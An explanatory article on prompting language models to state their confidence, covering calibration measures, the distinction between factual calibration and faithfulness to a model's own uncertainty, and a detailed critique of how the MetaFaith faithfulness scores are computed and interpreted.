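# Prompting language models to reflect on their own confidence

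## Asking a language model how sure it is

Confidence elicitation is the practice of getting a language model to report how likely its own answer is to be true. The simplest method adds one sentence to the question, such as "give your confidence as a percentage". This suits the many people who use a model through a company's website or programming interface and can see only its text. A more elaborate method, the reflection prompt, directs the model to examine its own certainty as it answers. Whether this gets a better report than the single sentence depends on what information the model has about its certainty and how it produces the report.

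### How a model produces its text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

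Even at temperature zero, the runs can differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He reports asking the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They differed because the load on the server changed how many requests were processed in a batch, which changed the order in which numbers were added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different result and change which token ranks highest. The two continuations were almost equally probable and rounding decided between them, so the split of 992 to 8 does not mean that the model was 99% sure of Queens. Researchers who want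 to estimate confidence from repeated answers therefore usually leave the temperature above zero.

The Feynman case also shows why a token probability is a poor measure of confidence in a claim. Queens is part of New York City, so the two continuations make nearly the same claim in different words. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability even if the model is sure of the claim. A false claim can also be made up of likely words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

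The prompt is the text a model reads before it writes. On a chat service, it includes at least a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and the user often never sees it. The user prompt is what the person types. Software joins these with the earlier replies into one long string, using a chat template that marks who wrote what. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models give higher confidence to an answer marked as their own than to the identical answer marked as the user's.

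Asking a language model how confident it is adds text to the model's input, which affects the output only by making some tokens more likely. If the model replies "80%", that figure is itself sampled, and nothing in this process ensures that it matches the probabilities from which the answer was sampled.

### What an outsider can see

Users of a hosted model mostly cannot read its token probabilities, record its internal activations or retrain it, as they could with a model running on their own machine. They can instead use black-box methods, which *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) defines as relying exclusively on inputs and outputs. With these methods, users can vary only the wording of the prompt and the number of times they send it.

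Hosts vary in how much they disclose, and some have come to disclose less. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series. (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer.) A user there still got some logprobs from GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. Developers can still use consistency sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, but each repetition requires another call. Asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer adds a few tokens to a single call.

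### Four forms of report

A model asked "In what year did the astronomer Tycho Brahe die?" could express its confidence in the correct answer, 1601, in several ways.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Number | 1601. Confidence: 80%. |
| Level | 1601. Confidence: high. |
| Hedge inside the answer | He probably died in 1601. |
| Refusal | I don't know the year of his death. |

The number and the level are verbalised confidence, an explicit score next to the answer. The hedge is closer to how people talk, and it can apply to one claim among several ("He died in Prague, probably in 1601"), whereas a single score has to cover the whole answer. But someone then has to judge how certain "probably" sounds. A refusal carries the least information, because it shows at most that confidence fell below some unknown threshold, and models also decline questions for other reasons. An answer with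 no marking, such as "He died in 1601", sounds nearly certain regardless of the model's confidence.

Researchers must convert verbal confidence levels to numbers before scoring them, and they have not settled on one method. Lin and colleagues used five words, each assigned the midpoint of one fifth of the scale, so the highest means 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven levels evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" means 1.0. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took their values for phrases such as "almost certain" from a social media survey of 123 people.

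### Scoring a report against the facts

Factual calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and only six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy in one number. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A score of zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong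 one. Lower scores are better. Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

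These measures can disagree badly. Here are three ways of reporting confidence on the same ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 80% on the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The flat 60% has perfect ECE but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check, while the third pattern has the worst ECE of the three but identifies every error. Tian and colleagues note the same weakness, since a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and reports 50% each time scores perfectly. ECE also depends on how predictions are binned, so a small difference between ECE figures from different papers means little. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models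 (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

All three measures compare the model's reported confidence with whether its answers are correct. Faithfulness is instead the agreement between reported confidence and intrinsic confidence, which is how sure the model actually is. Reflection prompts are mainly meant to improve faithfulness.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

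The first models to state calibrated confidence in words did so after special training. Lin and colleagues further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, on which its median accuracy was 21%. Each question came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. They then tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of questions. It did for questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where the trained model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant guess taken from the training set. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153).

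Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True), was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt contained twenty worked examples. Without examples it was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing any answer. They first tried having the model write out a percentage, saw no major gains in early experiments, and read the prediction from an extra output layer instead. A model trained this way on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Both methods used numbers from inside the model, which users of hosted chatbots mostly do not get.

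Companies train chat models on human ratings of their replies, which tends to make the models' token probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for its confidence often gave better-calibrated scores. For GPT-3.5 on a set of trivia questions, ECE was 0.140 from the model's probabilities and 0.068 from its stated scores. On school science questions, asking for a single score reduced ECE only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065. Claude 1's single stated scores, however, were less well calibrated than its probabilities on the science questions.

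The usual summary of this result, "stated scores beat token probabilities", omits how those probabilities were obtained. Most of the hosts did not supply them, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. The stated scores therefore beat agreement among repeated answers. Such agreement is also the usual estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence, so a stated score can come closer to the facts by moving away from the model's own uncertainty.

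Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. They gave five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, questions in arithmetic, law, ethics and other fields, with the instruction: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." The models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, a pattern the researchers suspect the models copied from human writing. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.627. In a separate comparison, methods that read token probabilities did little better, raising AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.605.

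The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian et al. tested whether stated confidence scores improve on an alternative, while Xiong et al. tested whether the scores are good enough to rely on. Their test questions also differ in difficulty. When simply asked for its confidence, GPT-4 had an expected calibration error of 0.024 on Tian's trivia questions and 0.310 on Xiong's grade-school mathematics problems.

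A prompt can improve calibration without making a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was told to reason step by step on those mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and gave 100% confidence to every answer. ECE fell to 0.064 because accuracy had risen close to the stated confidence. But identical confidence scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC dropped from 0.81 under the plain request to 0.5.

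### What a reflection prompt needs

None of those models is current, but the experiments raise the possibility that a model might report its confidence better if the prompt asked it to reflect on that confidence first than if simply asked how sure it is. *MetaFaith* (2025) proposes prompts of this kind, which need no training and can be given to any instruction-following model. The case for them depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

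1. **There is a degree of confidence to report.** If a model's repeated answers scatter for reasons unrelated to how sure it is, or if different ways of estimating its confidence give different results, a faithful report has no clear target.

2. **The process that writes the answer can draw on it.** Agreement among a hundred answers is a fact about a hundred runs, and no single run has access to the other ninety-nine. Something within the one run has to carry the information to the point where the model writes its score. The first premise can hold without this one. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a signal inside small open models that tracks how often they answer correctly, and a nearly unrelated one that tracks the confidence they state.

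3. **A prompt can make the report depend on it.** Lower scores are not enough. A prompt that moved every score from 95% to 75% would make an overconfident model look more modest, with the score still taking no account of which answers the model was unsure of.

4. **The words carry it to the reader on the right scale.** A model might use "likely" consistently for answers it gets right half the time, and readers would still take the word to mean more than that. Tian and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They scored GPT-3.5's confidence phrases first by what survey respondents took them to mean, then by how often the model had been right when it used them on other questions. On a test built around common misconceptions, the change of scale cut ECE from 0.306 to 0.125.

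## A report can match the model or match the facts

Researchers can test a model's stated confidence for factual calibration or for faithfulness, and a report can pass either test and fail the other. If a model states 90% confidence in an answer, a researcher could test calibration by collecting every answer the model gave at 90% and counting how many are true. To test faithfulness, the researcher could ask the same question twenty more times and count how many replies agree with the original answer.

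### Two definitions and four cases

Factual calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer can only be true or false.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the faithfulness of a single answer by comparing two numbers between 0 and 1 for each assertion in it. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion from its wording alone. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. An answer is perfectly faithful when the two numbers match for every assertion, and less faithful the further apart they are, whether the wording is too decisive or not decisive enough. The definition does not depend on whether the assertions are true.

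In the four cases below, a researcher asks a model the same question 20 times and compares the replies with the answer the user saw. The figures assume that readers take an unhedged statement as certain (1.0) and "maybe" as an even chance (0.5).

| The 20 repeated answers | Wording the user sees | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same wrong answer | Flat statement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
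| 12 agree, 8 contradict | Flat statement | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 agree, 8 contradict | "Maybe" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All give the right answer | "Maybe" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The answer that is wrong every time is perfectly faithful. Hedging makes another answer the least faithful of the four, because it suggests doubt even though the model gives the same correct answer every time.

Measuring factual calibration takes more than one question, so imagine 100 of each kind. Wrong answers stated flatly are overconfident by 100 percentage points, and right answers stated with a hedge are underconfident by 50. For questions where the model's answers split 12 to 8, calibration depends on how often the majority answer is true, which can't be determined from the split. If it is true on 60 of the 100 questions, flat wording is overconfident by 40 points and "maybe" is underconfident by 10. If it is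 true on all 100, flat wording is perfectly calibrated but still unfaithful to the model's 12-to-8 split.

Both kinds of flat error happen in practice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with just the date if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The format didn't let the model express doubt about a date, but it could have declined to answer.

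Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They asked Qwen and Llama models of various sizes trivia and science questions, taking one answer to each question at temperature zero and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. On the science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

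### Whether a model has one degree of confidence

These definitions assume the first premise, that the model has a degree of confidence to report. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that it is plausible that models have credences, meaning degrees of belief that help explain their behaviour as they do in people, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also argues that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

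Temperature is one of their reasons. Setting it to *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If only two one-token answers are possible and one has a 60% chance at temperature 1, that answer has a 69% chance at 0.5 and a 100% chance at zero, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no unlikely tokens excluded from sampling.

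Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which affects how to read their results. If a one-token wrong answer has a 95% chance at temperature 1 and a single rival has the other 5%, all 15 samples would repeat the wrong answer 46% of the time at temperature 1, but 96% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors they count as self-consistent would probably have varied at temperature 1.

The prompt also affects how probable an answer looks. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability. Format may explain part of the difference, since a bare question invites a full sentence, which makes a name alone an unlikely reply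 even if the model is confident in it. But AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as their average probability.

Signals of confidence within one model can also conflict. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model internally ranked the right answer to a factual question above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Consistency sampling would put the model's confidence in that answer at zero. For reasoning models, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that measured faithfulness on the same text varies with the confidence estimator, and suggests there may be no single underlying signal.

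The first premise therefore holds only in a modest form. For a given prompt and sampling settings, the model has a definite probability of contradicting its own answer if asked again. A report can be true or false about that probability whether or not the model has anything like a belief. But most people understand more than this by "I'm sure", which they would normally take as a comment on the evidence.

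### Ambiguous questions, varied wording and refusals

A model may answer the same question differently for reasons other than missing knowledge. If someone asks when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, some replies may give the book's release date and others the film's. Each reply could be correct under its own reading of the question, but the dates contradict each other, so measured confidence falls. Replying "I'm not sure" would match the low score but mislead the user, who needs to know that the question has two answers. Yona and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude ambiguous questions from their experiments, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle them.

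A researcher also has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose 20 replies about Barack Obama's birthplace divide evenly between "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii". Exact matching would put confidence in each at 50%, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this understates consistency. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common alternative, semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply each other and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. It still separates these two replies, because being born in Honolulu implies being born in Hawaii but not the reverse.

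Yona and colleagues use this example to justify counting contradictions instead, which gives both answers full confidence. But a weakness of their rule is that confidence in Honolulu would still be 100% if one reply named it and the other 19 said only "Hawaii".

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no factual errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and its replies always agree with one another. But its replies contain no claim whose decisiveness could be compared with the model's confidence. *MetaFaith*, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) and the 2024 experiments all leave refusals out of the score, so a model that always refuses gets no faithfulness score.

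Partial refusal causes more trouble in practice. In the 2024 experiments, models declined about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt and 10% when told to hedge if uncertain. The two prompts' scores therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions, so a comparison should include the refusal rates.

### The case for faithfulness

Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can in principle always access its intrinsic uncertainty, whereas it may not be able to tell which of its answers are true. Developers normally test an ordinary classifier's calibration on the same kind of labels they trained it on. A language model, however, learns to predict text, and a test of factual calibration then measures it against the truth. If the model cannot tell its true answers from its false ones, it can be calibrated only by giving them all the same unhelpful hedge.

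They add a thought experiment about a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of one of them. Calibrated wording would be something like "I think A, but I'm really not sure", which misrepresents how confident the model is. The example shows that honesty and calibration can differ, but it is a weak reason to prefer honesty, since most readers would be better off with the hedge.

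The later position paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), makes a more practical argument. It proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, and it argues against trying to remove errors by having models refuse whenever they are unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. Published methods mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

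Hedging avoids much of that loss. If a model has 60% intrinsic confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are true, refusing to give any of them prevents 40 errors but loses 60 true answers. Stating them all flatly presents 40 errors as facts. Hedging each one keeps the true answers and lets the user know to check them. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. The user still has to do the work of finding out which 40 are wrong.

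The position paper also argues that faithfulness is achievable where perfect accuracy is not. Accuracy requires information the model may lack, but faithfulness only requires matching the model's own uncertainty, and everything relevant to that is in its weights. This is true of the model as a whole, and anyone can estimate its uncertainty by sampling repeatedly. But it does not follow that a single run computes this uncertainty before writing its answer, as the second premise requires.

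### The objection that users want the truth

Someone who asks a model about a drug dose wants the correct figure. If the model gives the same wrong figure every time and states it without hedging, the answer is faithful to the model's confidence but doesn't help the user. That faithfulness may even do harm, because a user who has learned to trust the model's hedges will take their absence as a sign that the figure is safe to use.

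The reply is that a report can't flag an error when nothing in the model indicates it, but it can reveal uncertainty that does exist. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only adding knowledge will remove them. The strength of this reply depends on how many errors come with measurable uncertainty.

Tan and colleagues tested this on four open models. Semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the range was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance. A perfectly faithful report would therefore catch many of the inconsistent errors and almost none of the self-consistent ones. If inconsistent errors keep disappearing as models improve, the objection will apply to a growing share of the remaining errors.

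The phrase "no sign" is also too strong. Tan and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect wrong answers. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, or 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. So some of these errors leave a trace in the model that repeated answers do not reveal. A model that used this trace to hedge an answer it gives every time would help its user, but it would count as unfaithful under a consistency-based score. Yona and colleagues doubt that such traces exist for the whole range of rare facts, citing how poorly truth probes generalize to new material.

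A user who cannot run a probe can consult a different model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### Why improving one standard can worsen the other

A report can meet both standards only when the model's intrinsic confidence is factually calibrated, so that answers with 90% agreement are true 90% of the time. Suppose they are true only 60% of the time. If a developer adjusts the wording to match the facts, it will express 60% confidence, which is 30 points below the model's intrinsic confidence. If the developer matches the wording to the model instead, the answers will remain overconfident by 30 points.

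Changing a model's confidence can also go wrong. A model trained to give the same answer on every run can state its answers without hedging and still report its confidence faithfully, but the training doesn't make those answers more accurate.

*MetaFaith* looked for a link between the two standards in 16 models by correlating faithfulness with the ECE of intrinsic confidence across sets of questions and prompts. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. A positive correlation means the model was more faithful where its confidence was further from the facts. *MetaFaith* also found that two methods designed for factual calibration sharply reduced faithfulness.

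Developers can avoid this conflict if they plan for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly to report faithful scores, but added separate rewards for factual calibration and correct answers. They report that faithfulness improved without a loss of accuracy or factual calibration.

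## How faithfulness is scored and what the score rewards

Faithfulness compares how certain an answer sounds with how sure the model is of it. Neither can be measured directly, so researchers estimate them, mostly by using another language model, called the judge, for both. They then average the results over hundreds of questions to get one score between 0 and 1. Most claims that a prompt improves faithfulness are claims about this score, which a model can raise substantially with hedges that carry no information.

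### Scoring one answer

The procedure in *MetaFaith* has four steps, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

1. The judge splits the answer into assertions and strips out the hedges. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" gives "Obama is an American politician" and "Obama was born in 1961".
2. The judge rates how decisively the answer puts each assertion, from 0 to 1. Its prompt contains eleven rated examples, such as 0.689 for a sentence with "probably" in it.
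3. The researchers collect 20 more answers to the same question from the model.
4. The judge checks each assertion against each of the 20 answers. A consistent answer counts 1, an unclear one 0.5 and an inconsistent one 0, and the average is the model's intrinsic confidence. If 12 answers agree with an assertion, 4 are unclear and 4 disagree, confidence is (12 + 2) / 20 = 0.7.

The faithfulness of an answer with N assertions is then:

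F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose the judge rates the decisiveness of the two Obama assertions at 1.0 and 0.5, and the model's confidence in them is 0.9 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so F is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Because F is an average, padding raises it. If an answer states nine facts the model is sure of and one guess with a confidence of 0.1, all without hedging, F is still 0.91, even though the reader most needs to know about the guess.

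Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model would agree with its own answer half the time, an estimate from 20 random draws will fall between 0.3 and 0.7 in about 95% of cases. F counts a gap in either direction as a loss, so these errors don't cancel out over many questions, and even a perfectly faithful model would score somewhat below 1.

Another problem is that *MetaFaith* reports using beam search to collect the 20 answers. Beam search looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing them at random. The 20 texts all differ, and each counts equally however probable it is. A model that would say "Paris" 95 times in 100 could have several other cities among its 20 texts, and its measured confidence would then be far too low. The examples printed for GPT-4o-Mini repeat one text many times, which beam search wouldn't do, so that model's answers must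 be ordinary samples. For the open models, though, the measured confidence may not be the chance of agreement that the definition calls for.

### What uninformative wording earns

Scoring a whole dataset by its mean F favours models that happen to be confident, as Yona and colleagues pointed out in 2024. If a model never hedges, its mean F equals its average confidence, so it scores 0.8 on questions where its average confidence is 0.8.

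The cMFG score, short for conditional mean faithful generation, gives each range of confidence equal weight. Researchers sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness score F within each bin, and average the ten results. A handful of answers with confidence around 0.3 therefore count as much as several hundred around 1.

Equal weighting makes it possible to calculate what a model earns when its wording ignores its confidence. What follows is a derivation from the definition, not an experimental result. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness *d*, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The answers with confidence below *d* add d²/2 to the average gap, and those above it add (1 − d)²/2. The score is therefore:

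1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2, which equals 0.75 − (d − 0.5)²

A model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.75. It scores 0.50 if it always sounds certain and 0.75 if it says "about even" for everything. If its decisiveness varies at random, its score is the average of this formula over the decisiveness values, or about 0.67 when all levels are equally likely.

The table adds two models whose wording does depend on confidence. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when more decisive wording always goes with higher confidence and 0 when decisiveness and confidence are unrelated.

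| Wording | cMFG score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always a flat statement | 0.50 | undefined |
| Decisiveness of 0 or 1, by coin toss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rises with confidence, but only from 0.8 to 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Any decisiveness from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always "probably" (taken as 0.69) | 0.71 | undefined |
| Always "about even" | 0.75 | undefined |
| Equal to confidence | 1.00 | 1 |

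The model in the third row is overconfident, but a reader used to it could tell exactly which answers it was least confident in. It still scores lower than a model that uses "probably" in every answer.

These results don't fit well with how the papers interpret the score. Yona and colleagues took 0.5 as the baseline because, they wrote, a model earns it either by always answering decisively or by answering at a random level of decisiveness. Always answering decisively does earn 0.5, but answering at a random level earns it when the level is a coin toss between 0 and 1, not when it is drawn evenly from the whole scale. *MetaFaith* likewise describes models that score below 0.5 as worse than random. In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues equate 0.5 with decisiveness that is independent of confidence, and they interpret leading models' typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as weak alignment,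 though those scores are equally compatible with no alignment.

So a prompt can raise the score just by making a model hedge more. Lowering the decisiveness of every answer from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.66. In *MetaFaith*'s comparison on trivia questions, the best type of reflection prompt averaged 0.75. A model that said "about even" on every answer would also score 0.75 if all ten bins were full, so the score alone can't show whether the prompts produced uniform hedging.

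A rank correlation can show whether a model is more decisive when it is more confident, because uniform or random hedging doesn't produce a positive correlation. *MetaFaith* reports this correlation for 16 models under the plain prompts, and for 14 of them it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged a respectable 0.62 on cMFG with the best plain prompt for each dataset, but its correlation was only 0.12. These correlations compare average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets, so a model could hedge its less confident answers within each dataset and still show no pattern in the averages. A correlation across single answers to the same set of questions is a more useful test.

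The correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores scale. The overconfident model in the third row gets a perfect score, although a new user would take its least certain answers to be 80% likely to be correct. A good argument for using a prompt therefore needs both figures.

### Empty bins and the revised score

The calculation above assumes that every bin contains answers, but often some are empty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* describes a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so six of its ten bins are empty. If researchers count an empty bin as zero, the model scores 0.4. If they skip empty bins, it scores 1, but then the scores of two models may cover different parts of the confidence scale.

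Some of the scores in *MetaFaith* seem to result from empty bins. When single-assertion answers fill all ten bins, the score can't fall below 0.20 even if the wording is as wrong as possible, because an answer with confidence near 0.5 can't be off by much more than half the scale. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 0.00 on a hallucination-detection test under all five plain prompts.

The same applies to *MetaFaith*'s finding that methods for factual calibration harm faithfulness. With one of them, Shifting Attention to Relevance, which estimates uncertainty from the more relevant tokens, scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. All 16 of the lower scores are under the 0.20 floor, which worse wording alone can't explain. The method may have concentrated the confidence estimates in a few bins, in which case the drop is weak evidence of how well wording and confidence match.

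The revised score, cMFG*, avoids empty bins by sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into bins with equal numbers of answers. The score is the average of F over the bins, weighted by how much of the confidence scale each bin covers. This approximates the average faithfulness over the range of confidence that the model shows. The perfectly faithful model with confidence from 0.6 to 1.0 now scores 1.

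The drawback is that the score no longer has a fixed baseline. If confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that never hedges scores 0.80, and one whose wording always has a decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.90. Confident models therefore regain some of the advantage that cMFG was designed to remove. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.914 on competition mathematics problems with an average decisiveness of 0.974 and an average confidence of 0.943, so it could have scored about the same by never hedging.

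Weighting bins by width also gives outliers a lot of influence. Suppose 1,000 answers are split into ten bins of 100, with one answer at a confidence of 0.1 and the others spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The lowest bin then stretches from 0.1 to about 0.82 and gets 80% of the weight, although all but one of its answers lie above 0.8.

The gain from training that Liu and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B may partly reflect a change of formula. They adopted cMFG* because cMFG is sensitive to the distribution of confidence, but their scores for the untrained model are probably cMFG scores. On all ten datasets, those scores match to two decimals the cMFG scores that *MetaFaith* gives for the model's best plain prompts. Two different formulas would be unlikely to agree that closely on every dataset.

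### Other estimates of confidence

An appendix to *MetaFaith* recalculates cMFG using five other estimates of confidence in place of the agreement among repeated answers. The test used 1,000 trivia questions, four models (GPT-4o-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and two prompts, one of which asked for hedges.

| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | Range of cMFG scores |
|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.50 to 0.59 |
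| Probability of the answer's whole text | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| P(True), the probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| One stated score | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Four guesses with a stated probability for each | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Stated scores combined over 20 answers | 0.02 to 0.10 |

*MetaFaith* concludes that the alternative estimates align poorly with the models' wording, and that stated numbers and hedges don't agree. Both conclusions may be right, but this test is weak evidence for them. Half of the 40 scores for the alternative estimates are below 0.20, which again suggests empty bins. Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, so a single stated figure is especially likely to leave bins empty.

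*MetaFaith* measures confidence by agreement among answers, partly because this method is well established, but also because other estimates had aligned poorly with the decisiveness of the wording in early trials. Choosing the measure that best matches the wording makes models look more faithful than another choice would.

### Consistent doubt and changing answers

Agreement among answers can also be a poor measure of confidence when the model repeatedly admits that it doesn't know. One trivia question in *MetaFaith* is who wrote *The New Troy*, for which the answer key gives Alexandre Dumas. GPT-4o-Mini replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. None of the repeated answers named anyone, and nearly all called the author "uncertain", "unconfirmed" or something similar.

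The judge treated "the author is uncertain" as an assertion and found that the other answers agreed with it, so the model's confidence was 1.0. The wording's decisiveness was 0.35, which makes F 0.35. *MetaFaith* presents this as an example of hedging despite high confidence. A more natural description is that the model did not know who wrote the book and said so every time. If it had stated flatly that nobody knows who the author is, which is false, it would have scored close to 1.

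The first step is supposed to remove refusals, which *MetaFaith* counted as at most 5% of replies in every setting. That count includes only the refusals that the judge recognised. It is unclear how often the judge misses a disguised refusal, but a prompt that encourages models to admit doubt will probably produce more disguised refusals.

A second difficulty is that prompts can change the repeated answers as well as the wording of the scored answer. The repeated answers that *MetaFaith* prints include replies such as "I'm not certain, but it might have been Mani Ratnam", so they evidently come from the same hedging prompt as the original answer. A new prompt therefore gives a new measurement of confidence. Suppose a model states, without hedging, an answer that it would repeat 60% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.4. If another prompt makes it repeat that answer 90% of the time, the gap shrinks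 to 0.1 with no change in the wording.

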